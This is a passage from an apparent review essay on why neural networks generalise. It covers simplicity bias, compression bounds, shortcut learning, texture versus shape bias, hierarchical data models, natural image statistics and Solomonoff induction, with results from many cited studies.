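A description's length depends on the language it is written in, so Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that a single function can be called simple in any absolute sense. Wilson answers that a program can translate between any two languages, and that it usually takes up at most kilobytes, which is negligible beside large data sets. But those kilobytes matter when the data set is small. Adding 10 kilobytes to the 0.38-kilobyte digit classifier would raise the gap in the simple formula from 0.13 to 0.69, so the bound would still be valid but would guarantee very little.

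Sterkenburg and colleagues also object that compression bounds are tight only if some function that fits the data has a short description. The theorem doesn't provide such a function, and whether one exists depends on the problem. A bound can therefore guarantee that a network will do well on new data without explaining why training could find a compressible solution. Finzi and colleagues concede that their own measure of information "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

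An advantage of these bounds is that researchers can calculate them without assuming that the world is simple. They train a network, measure its training error and compressed size, and calculate the guarantee from those measurements. They can then test what the compressed size depends on.

Lotfi and colleagues did this with a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each with 500,000 parameters. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network became much less compressible and lost its advantage, while the fully connected network was unaffected. When they shuffled the labels instead, neither network had an informative bound at any level of compression. The short description therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture, and the theorem can't explain why photographs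 allow a short description.

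## On which tasks does a preference for simple functions help?

A preference for simple functions can help only if the function a network should learn is fairly simple. Goldblum and colleagues argue that most real tasks meet this condition, so one general preference can serve nearly all of them. Researchers have since found exceptions in experiments with tables, arithmetic and ambiguous images.

### How compressible real data are

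Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, a standard compression program, to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When they shuffled the data first, it compressed to 837 megabytes. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.4 gigabytes unshuffled and 9.7 gigabytes shuffled.

A network can also be used to compress labels, because a label predicted with high probability needs only a short codeword. With ten equally common classes, a label takes 3.3 bits without a network, but only 0.15 bits if the network gives it a probability of 0.9. To the size of the compressed labels, Goldblum and colleagues added the size of the compressed network and about 2.5 kilobytes of code. The total was still well below the size of the raw labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried.

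They also tested whether an image model works on data that aren't images. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. A small convolutional network still did well, and its compressed size guaranteed an upper limit on its error that was close to its actual test error. A general preference for compressible functions can therefore help a lot even when locality doesn't. The experiment doesn't show that a convolutional network is the best choice for a table.

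One experiment tested GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, on number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which is (2 + i) × i for i = 0, 1, 2, 3. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's shortest formula grew longer. This preference could have come from the huge amount of text GPT-3 was trained on, so another experiment tested untrained GPT-2 models on strings made from two symbols. When the strings were ten symbols long, these models produced repetitive patterns far more often than irregular ones.

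For strings of 100 symbols, however, complexity averaged 98.00 for the untrained model and 98.36 for random strings. Repetitive strings are so rare that making each one much more likely barely changes the average. After training on text, the smallest GPT-2 averaged 60.81 and the largest 46.34. By this measure, about 99% of the smallest model's preference for simple strings came from training and about 1% from the architecture and its random weights.

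Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle both small and large data sets. They demonstrated this by blending the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, with those of a vision transformer, and penalising the transformer's share:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
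| Vision transformer | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Blend | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The blend nearly matched the better model each time, with a small loss on CIFAR-100. But the researchers chose which model to treat as the simple one, and all three tasks were image classification.

### Learning an activation function for each task

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Damien Teney and colleagues looked for tasks where a different bias works better. Since ReLU is one of the main reasons that random networks compute simple functions, they fitted a separate activation function to each data set. They defined each activation function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, which allows almost any shape.

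An inner loop trains a network from new random weights while keeping the activation function fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the heights to reduce the error on examples that the inner loop didn't use. Each round starts from different weights and splits the data differently, so the activation function can't adapt to one network. Finally, the researchers fix the activation function and train new networks with it in the usual way.

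They measured a trained network's complexity by its total variation. They drew a straight path between two training examples with different labels, recorded the network's output at 100 points along it, and subtracted the straight line between the first and last outputs. They then added up the absolute changes between consecutive points and averaged the total over 200 paths. A linear function scores 0. An output that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 scores 2, and one that does so twice scores 4.

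The study covered more than 20 data sets. On four image classification tasks, the learned functions helped little or not at all. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many transformers use. When it started from a flat line, it found a wave that dies away on both sides and works about as well. ReLU is therefore a good choice for these images, but not the only one.

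The same images were much harder when the network had to give the class as a single number, a task called regression. In the clothing data, a T-shirt is class 0 and a shirt is class 6, so two similar pictures can need very different outputs. Here the learned functions helped:

| Task | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, as a number | 76.7% | 79.7% |
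| Clothing, as a number | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| House numbers, as a number | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10, as a number | 16.1% | 22.6% |
| 22 algorithmic tasks, average | 19.9% | 61.5% |

The more complex networks were more accurate in regression but not in classification. The gains from learned activation functions were quite specific to each data set. The function learned on house numbers lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 61.0%, and three of the four functions did worse than ReLU on average across the four data sets.

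Teney and colleagues also used 16 tables from real applications. Ordinary ReLU networks usually did worse than decision trees, which split the data at thresholds such as "income above 30,000". In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Learned activation functions closed the gap with trees, and learning a separate function for each input column worked even better, sometimes beating the trees. Like trees, these networks had sharp boundaries at particular values of single columns. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and simple functions did best on one about credit-card defaults.

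The algorithmic tasks included addition modulo 27, in which the answer returns to 0 after 26. ReLU networks often fitted the training examples long before they did well on new ones, a delay called grokking. Networks with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy on this task about ten times faster. The learned function looked like a sine wave, which suits a sum that repeats every 27 steps. The 61.5% in the table comes from one function learned on all 22 tasks together, so it doesn't show how well that function would do on a new task.

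Complexity doesn't explain every gain. On house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same total variation, so the search found some useful preference that total variation doesn't measure. The experiments also used only small, fully connected networks, because the method has to train a new network at every step of the outer loop.

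In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) criticised total variation because it can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. They instead compared how strongly a network responds to gradual and to rapid changes across an image. They applied this measure to CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with captions. In one model, making the activation function smoother raised the ratio of the two responses from 1.59 to 2.42 but hardly changed a score based on total variation.

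The best strength of the simplicity bias differed even among image tasks. Models with a stronger bias did better on images unlike those used in fine-tuning, but models with a weaker bias were harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the pixels.

### When a simple cue competes with the intended one

A preference for simplicity can also mislead a network when two cues predict the training labels. Colour distinguishes most swans from most bears, for example, but it fails on a polar bear. Researchers call reliance on such a cue "shortcut learning".

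*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. The boundary needs one piece if high values always mean one class and low values the other, and six if the classes alternate in seven bands.

In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired 1 with a truck. Four types of convolutional network classified these images perfectly but ignored the photographs. Swapping the photographs at random did not affect their accuracy, but swapping the digits reduced it to chance. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

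No amount of such data can show which cue the designer intended, and a Bayesian with a strong prior for simple functions would also choose the digits. But Shah and colleagues found that networks can rely on a simple cue even when it is less reliable than the alternatives. In their artificial data, the simple cue could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of many seven-band cues could give 100%. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on new examples and did not use the bands. When the researchers removed the simple cue, the networks learned the bands perfectly.

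A preference for short descriptions doesn't fully explain this failure. The networks fitted at least 98% of the training examples, so they had memorised many of the exceptions to the simple cue. The list of exceptions grows with the data, while the rule for seven bands stays the same length, so with enough data that rule is shorter than the simple cue plus its exceptions. Gradient descent probably contributes to the failure, since it fits the simple cue early and then has little error left to correct.

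The architecture matters as well. Teney and colleagues trained networks on similar collages with ten classes. Networks with ReLU reached about 10% accuracy on the photographs alone, no better than chance. An activation function learned for the photographs made the networks rely more on them, but with long enough training the networks still came to rely mainly on the digits. Learning that function also required extra images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the information about which cue mattered came from the researchers rather than from the ambiguous training set.

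### Texture and shape in photographs

The best-known claim about shortcuts in real photographs comes from a 2018 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks mostly classified them by texture.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the usual score as

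shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the number of images in which a network names the shape, divided by the number in which it names either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 20 images, the texture in 60 and something else in the rest has a shape bias of 0.25. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that a standard ResNet-50 names the texture in 70–80% of trials. It also found that removing the texture from the background raises the score, although the object's shape stays the same.

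Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise other objections. The texture in the original images often included pieces of the second object's outline. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of the normal accuracy remained:

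| Viewer | Cut into 36 pieces and shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (convolutional) | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Smoothing the texture did much less harm than shuffling the pieces, so the researchers conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the large difference between them comes from training. Part of that difference may simply be due to modern training often blanking out pieces of images, which resembles the shuffling test.

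Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images. It depended more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images, where classes such as fields have no characteristic outline. A preference for texture is therefore not a fixed property of convolution, and it is useful for some kinds of images.

Researchers still disagree about current models, partly because they use different tests. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again used images whose shape and texture conflict, and found that standard vision networks favour texture, while language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) warns that a preference score does not show how well a model uses either cue. By that paper's own measure, training on mixed or partly masked images makes models use both.

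### Data built from parts within parts

A face contains eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges, and a sentence contains phrases, which consist of words. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of structure using artificial data called the Random Hierarchy Model. A class label expands into s symbols, each symbol expands into s more, and so on for L levels. At every expansion there are m equally good alternatives, like synonyms. The network receives only the bottom row of symbols and the label.

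Suppose there are two classes and three levels, and every symbol expands into a pair in one of three ways. The label requires one choice, its two symbols require two, and their four symbols require four. That makes seven choices with three options each, so each class has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible inputs of eight symbols. Cagnetta and colleagues found that shallow networks need a fixed share of all possible inputs, while networks deeper than the hierarchy need only about n_c × mᴸ examples, where n_c is the number of classes:

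| Levels | Symbols per input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4,374 | about 54 |
| 4 | 16 | about 29 million | about 162 |
| 5 | 32 | about 10¹⁵ | about 486 |

(The formula is most accurate when m is large, so these small numbers are only rough.)

Depth helps because a network can solve the task one level at a time. Pairs that come from the same symbol are interchangeable, so they are equally common within any given class. Once a layer has learned which pairs are interchangeable, it can replace each pair with a single symbol, which halves the length of the input. The next layer can then solve a smaller version of the same problem.

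Learning requires enough examples for the differences between these frequencies to exceed the random error in the counts. If each level has v symbols, the true frequencies differ between pairs by a relative amount of about √(mv/mᴸ). With P training examples, the random error is about √(n_c·mv/P). The two are equal when P = n_c·mᴸ.

Cagnetta and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional and fully connected networks, so the pattern depends on depth more than on convolution. But it disappeared in lazy training, where hidden layers don't learn features, and when the researchers chose the rules so that no single group of symbols was informative about the class. With those rules, deep convolutional networks stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Parity is the smallest example of such a task.

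Like parity, a hierarchical function has a short description but is not smooth. With five levels, 42 rules determine the classes of about 10¹⁵ inputs, but changing a single symbol can change the class. Deep networks can still learn such functions if small parts of the input are correlated with the class.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time can learn such data from roughly mᴸ examples. The network already groups the symbols correctly. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples remains a conjecture. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a related result for residual networks given no information about the hierarchy.

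Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, studied language models that generate the bottom row of a tree from left to right. A model that uses only a limited stretch of earlier symbols loses the connections between distant parts, unless that stretch grows in proportion to the whole text. If the model can also write intermediate notes, the memory it needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Transformers trained on these artificial languages behaved as predicted.

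Evidence that real data have this structure is less direct. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 alternatives at each expansion. The formula then gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This is a weak test, because they chose values that seemed reasonable and the range is wide. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* reports a stronger test, in which a theory of hierarchical data predicts an abrupt change at a certain point in the diffusion process, and experiments found that change with both images and text.

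## Does a match between prior and data explain the success?

A bias toward simple functions helps with photographs but hurts with some tabular datasets, so a function's simplicity can't be the whole reason it predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap in the explanation. Researchers have shown that many networks are biased toward simple functions, but concluding that this bias is why they do well on new data requires a further step. The new explanation lacks a theorem for that step, whereas classical learning theory had one for the corresponding step.

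### What the classical theorem covers

The capacity of a class of functions measures how freely its members can fit arbitrary labels. By the classical theorem, if the capacity is finite, then with enough training examples every function in the class has nearly the same error on new data as on the training data, whatever the source of the data.

For example, suppose someone picks 1,000 functions before seeing 10,000 training examples. With 95% confidence, none of them has a true error more than 0.022 above its training error. This bound depends only on the number of functions, so it is the same for straight lines as for tables filled in by coin toss. The functions sin(αx), by contrast, have infinite capacity, even though their formula is short and has one adjustable number. Any number of points can be placed so that, for every pattern of positive and negative outputs, some value of α produces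 it.

An overparameterised network can fit random labels, so its capacity is too large for the theorem to be useful. The new explanation relies instead on which function the network prefers among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that "simple" now describes an individual function, and they know of no comparable theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to low error. (Compression bounds come closest, but they still depend on the data allowing a short description.)

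Classical theory also needs a suitable assumption, since a small class of functions gives low error only if it contains a good one. But a bad choice of class can be detected from its high training error. An interpolating network has zero training error whether or not its preference suits the task, as the random-label experiment showed. The gap between its training and test error can also be unavoidably large. If 20% of labels are wrong at random in both training and new data, even the best classifier disagrees with 20% of new labels. A network that fits every training label therefore has a gap of at least 20 percentage points, however much data it trains on.

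### Two equally small classes

Ebtekar and colleagues show how little the classical theorem helps in choosing between functions. In their example with the numbers 0 to 18, where 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves, two functions that fit in arithmetic modulo 19 are

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

The product is zero at all three observed inputs. For the input 0, however, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9.

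f₁ is one of 361 straight lines, and f₂ is one of 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. These two classes have the same capacity. If the three labels were random, each class would have a 1 in 19 chance of containing a function that fits. So we can't reject f₂ just because it is also one of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less.

Ebtekar and colleagues ask what, apart from our existing preference for straight lines, makes the second class look tailored to the data. Changing the notation reverses the roles. If we record each output y as z = y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), then f₂ becomes the straight line z = x and f₁ becomes a cubic. Low degree isn't a reliable sign of simplicity either. A function that gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others is easy to state, but any polynomial that matches it has degree at least 10.

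Choosing a measure such as Lempel–Ziv complexity in advance avoids part of this problem, but researchers still need to explain why the right answers for photographs and sentences score well on that measure.

### Does physics make the world simple?

One reply is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of induction, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and accepts that nothing can ultimately justify this principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that inferring simplicity from this success does not explain the success.

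Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give a more specific version of this argument, based on physics. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 values per pixel. An arbitrary rule for recognising cats would need a separate probability for each image, but networks with only thousands or millions of parameters classify images well. Lin and colleagues argue that this is possible because physical processes generate the data, and the laws governing those processes usually have a few convenient properties.

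They illustrate this with a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. To describe how probable each recording is, one can write the logarithm of its probability as a polynomial in the n pressures. Each further assumption reduces the number of coefficients:

| Assumption about the log-probability | Coefficients | With n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It has no terms above second order | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
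| Only neighbouring moments interact directly | 2n | 2,000 |
| The same rule applies at every moment | 3 | 3 |

Convolution also builds in the last two assumptions, locality and translation symmetry. Networks can approximate such polynomials with few hidden units, because four are enough to multiply two numbers as accurately as desired. Depth helps when the data come from a process with several stages, because a deep network can undo the stages one at a time. For example, an animal's species influences its shape and colouring, which determine a picture once the lighting and viewpoint are fixed.

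This argument explains why a network of manageable size can represent useful functions. Lin and colleagues set aside how quickly networks learn, and they don't show that a random or trained network favours these functions over others that fit the data. They also acknowledge that the convenient properties are fragile, since if some of the variables in a simple physical system go unrecorded, the distribution of the rest is usually complicated.

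The match between prior and data depends on the task as well as the input. A photograph shows a physical scene, but determining whether it has an odd number of bright pixels requires computing a parity function, which networks learn badly. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) therefore doubts that physics alone makes the functions we want to learn local. It suggests that local methods are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. On that view, the match is partly a result of which questions people ask.

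### Do people put the patterns there?

Another reply is that the people who produce the data deserve more of the credit. They decide what to photograph, which categories to use and which examples to keep, and these choices may leave simple patterns for a network to find. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that nobody has to insert a particular pattern by hand, as long as collecting and sorting the data makes some simple pattern available and the network can search a huge range of possibilities.

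Dataset construction could plausibly explain the match between prior and data for CIFAR-10, whose creators chose ten distinct classes and selected clear pictures. This explanation is weaker for language models, because people write most text for other people and developers collect it with comparatively little sorting. The structure of sentences must therefore come mainly from language itself.

### The statistics of photographs

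A more modest reply drops the idea of one preference that suits every task and looks for the structure in each domain. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, do this for images. They start with photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that the physicists Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey park in the 1990s. Ruderman and Bialek measured how much the brightness varies at each spatial frequency k, where a high k means fine detail. This power followed the rule

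S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19

Doubling the frequency therefore divides the power by about 3.5, whether the details are coarse or fine. The distribution of contrast also kept its shape when they averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 × 32, which is similar to zooming out. Even turning every pixel black or white only changed η to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the pattern with a simple model in which cardboard shapes of many sizes, each painted a random shade of grey, fall onto the ground and partly cover one another. Two points on the same visible shape have the same brightness, and the brightnesses of points on different shapes are unrelated. If the sizes of the shapes follow a power law, the correlations between points do too. Real scenes are similar because they contain objects of many sizes at many distances, so a photograph consists of fairly smooth regions with abrupt edges at every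 scale.

Batterman and Woodward argue that networks suit this structure because gradient descent favours functions with small weights, and these functions mostly change gradually. They also describe work by Levi and Oz, who found similar power laws in the correlations of several standard image collections, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

These power laws describe only pairs of pixels, which isn't enough to tell a dog from a cat. Levi and Oz also made artificial Gaussian data with the same power law, and those data contain no objects. Batterman and Woodward therefore put more weight on correlations among three or more pixels. With the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, they calculated how often two or three pixels at fixed distances from one another are all white in handwritten digits. The three-pixel patterns distinguished digits such as 4 and 7 much better than the two-pixel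 patterns did.

They also cite evidence that networks use this information. Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on imitations of CIFAR-10 that preserved its averages and pairwise correlations, and then on imitations that also preserved more complex statistics. The results suggest that networks trained by gradient descent learn the averages first, then the pairwise correlations and finally the higher-order ones.

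Image statistics are a better explanation than a general appeal to simplicity, because researchers can measure them without training a network. But they can't be the whole explanation. In the random-label experiment, the photographs and their correlations stayed the same, yet the network learned nothing useful about new photographs. The labels must also depend on the images in a way that suits the network.

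Batterman and Woodward predict that current networks will do worse on data without this structure, and cite the networks' difficulties with tabular data. Those difficulties were already well known, so they only weakly support the prediction. Goldblum and colleagues' small convolutional network also did well on tabular data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the turn to individual domains a retreat, since it replaces one general principle with a separate investigation for each kind of data. But if photographs and text suit networks for different reasons, the explanation requires separate investigations.

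### Can past success justify a prior?

Ebtekar and colleagues show that we already assume a bias when we infer that convolutional networks and transformers will probably work on the next problem because they worked on many earlier ones. The counting argument applies to learning from past tasks just as it applies to learning from past examples. Suppose a learner has seen 1,000 complete functions on the numbers 0 to 18, and every one was a straight line. There are 19¹⁹ possible functions for the next task, about 2 × 10²⁴. If every sequence of tasks is equally likely, each of these functions is still equally likely to come next.

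Evolution has the same problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the same 19 numbers. A creature survives the day only if its function maps that day's number to itself. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors map those three numbers correctly. But if every function was equally common in the original population, only 1 in 19 of these survivors lives through a fourth day with a new number, the same proportion as on the first day. Selection works like Bayesian updating here, and it improves survival on new inputs only if the original population was already uneven in a helpful way.

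Molecules form simple computing mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so the first population would have contained more simple ones. This helps explain why evolution works, but it doesn't prove that the next environment will favor the same functions.

### A prior over every program

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an attempt at a prior for all purposes. It predicts the next bit of a sequence by considering every possible computer program and giving each L-bit program a weight of 2^(−L). Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A 20-bit program that repeats "01" forever predicts 0, while a 30-bit program that repeats it five times and then prints only ones predicts 1. Between these two, the odds favour 0 by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

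Programs can also give probabilities. If program i gives the whole sequence x the probability νᵢ(x), the combined prediction is

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x), with wᵢ = 2^(−Lᵢ)

This sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/νᵢ(x)) + Lᵢ

Each logarithm is a predictor's total loss in bits. The combined predictor's total loss therefore exceeds program i's by at most Lᵢ bits on a sequence of any length. If program i is 1,000 bits long, the extra loss over a million predictions averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction. If a random process with computable probabilities produces the sequence, the predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

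But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs will ever produce another bit. An argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable method could have the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit at every step, even though a program that runs the predictor and outputs the chosen bit would get every answer right.

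### Favouring what one can already reach

The weights also depend on the programming language. One language might have a short command for f₁ and another for f₂, and with only three observations the choice of language can decide the prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving every program access to all the information the learner already has, such as software, books and earlier data. They then favour programs that are short given that information. The text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but a short command can retrieve it for anyone with internet access.

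This distinguishes the two functions modulo 19. A short program can produce f₁ given only that 4 maps to 4, but a program has to contain the equivalent of all three observations to single out f₂. The theory allows the order to be different for someone whose files already gave f₂ a special place.

They prove that another method can do much better than this predictor only if its code contains information about the data that the learner's sources lack. Such information could come from last-minute access to the test answers, but not from a random string in the code. No small program can create such information, so no realistic method has a large advantage over this predictor.

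Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no realistic alternative is much better than their predictor, but they acknowledge that they "cannot be sure" it will be accurate. On random labels, for example, the predictor and its alternatives would all fail. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use such a prior, but it doesn't explain why photographs and sentences are predictable. The link to real networks is also tentative, because they leave open whether the bias of wide networks towards functions that narrow ones can compute extends to all short programs.

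Tom Sterkenburg raised several objections to the general approach earlier in 2026, in *Solomonoff induction*. The convergence guarantee requires giving every program some weight, but it doesn't require favoring short ones. It would still hold if the first million short programs got tiny weights, so it isn't evidence for Occam's razor. By Putnam's argument, any computable approximation loses the guarantee. Every computable method also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction relative to some programming language, so describing a neural network as one is uninformative unless somebody specifies the language and defends the choice.

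Giving programs access to existing information helps with the choice of language but doesn't remove the other difficulties. Sterkenburg concludes that the prior of any real learner remains an assumption that nothing ultimately justifies. Mingard and colleagues found that a network's prior agrees with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which he thinks may be significant but calls only "a starting point". The useful question is which kinds of data the assumption suits. Even a partial answer is valuable, because a scientist can explain why a prior suits one kind of data without proving that all data must be of that kind.

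### What would make the explanation testable

If researchers call a task simple only after a network has learned it, they can't be proved wrong when they say the network succeeded because its prior matched the data. To test this explanation properly, they would measure the prior on untrained networks and fix the measure of simplicity in advance. They would then predict which new tasks the network will learn, how many examples it will need and where it will fail. The tasks should not be ones that engineers used to choose the architecture.

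Some results come close to testing whether the match explains the success. Trained networks do poorly on the parity functions that random networks rarely compute, and Zhang and Louis's marginal-likelihood bound ranked image collections by difficulty. But computing that bound requires the training labels, so it can't explain why the prior suits them. A fuller test would predict the marginal likelihood from properties of the data, such as the correlations that Batterman and Woodward describe, and then use that prediction to predict the test error.

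An architecture's hard limits are easier to predict than its preferences. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that fully connected ReLU networks approach straight lines far from their training data. Suppose a network learns x² on inputs from −1 to 4 and then continues along the tangent at 4. At 10 it predicts 64 instead of 100, and more examples between −1 and 4 won't correct this. The same property helps when the true function is a straight line. The paper also cites a study of 20,910 models by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, in which the type of architecture predicted which models would generalise beyond their training distribution.

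These predictions concern inputs unlike the training data, while the original puzzle is about new examples of the same kind. To test the explanation on such examples, researchers could change one property of a data set at a time and predict the effect on accuracy before training. Lukoianov and colleagues did something similar when they added a faint W to their training images. Batterman and Woodward's account doesn't yet predict how much accuracy a network should lose if someone removes the three-pixel correlations from CIFAR-10 but keeps the pairwise ones.
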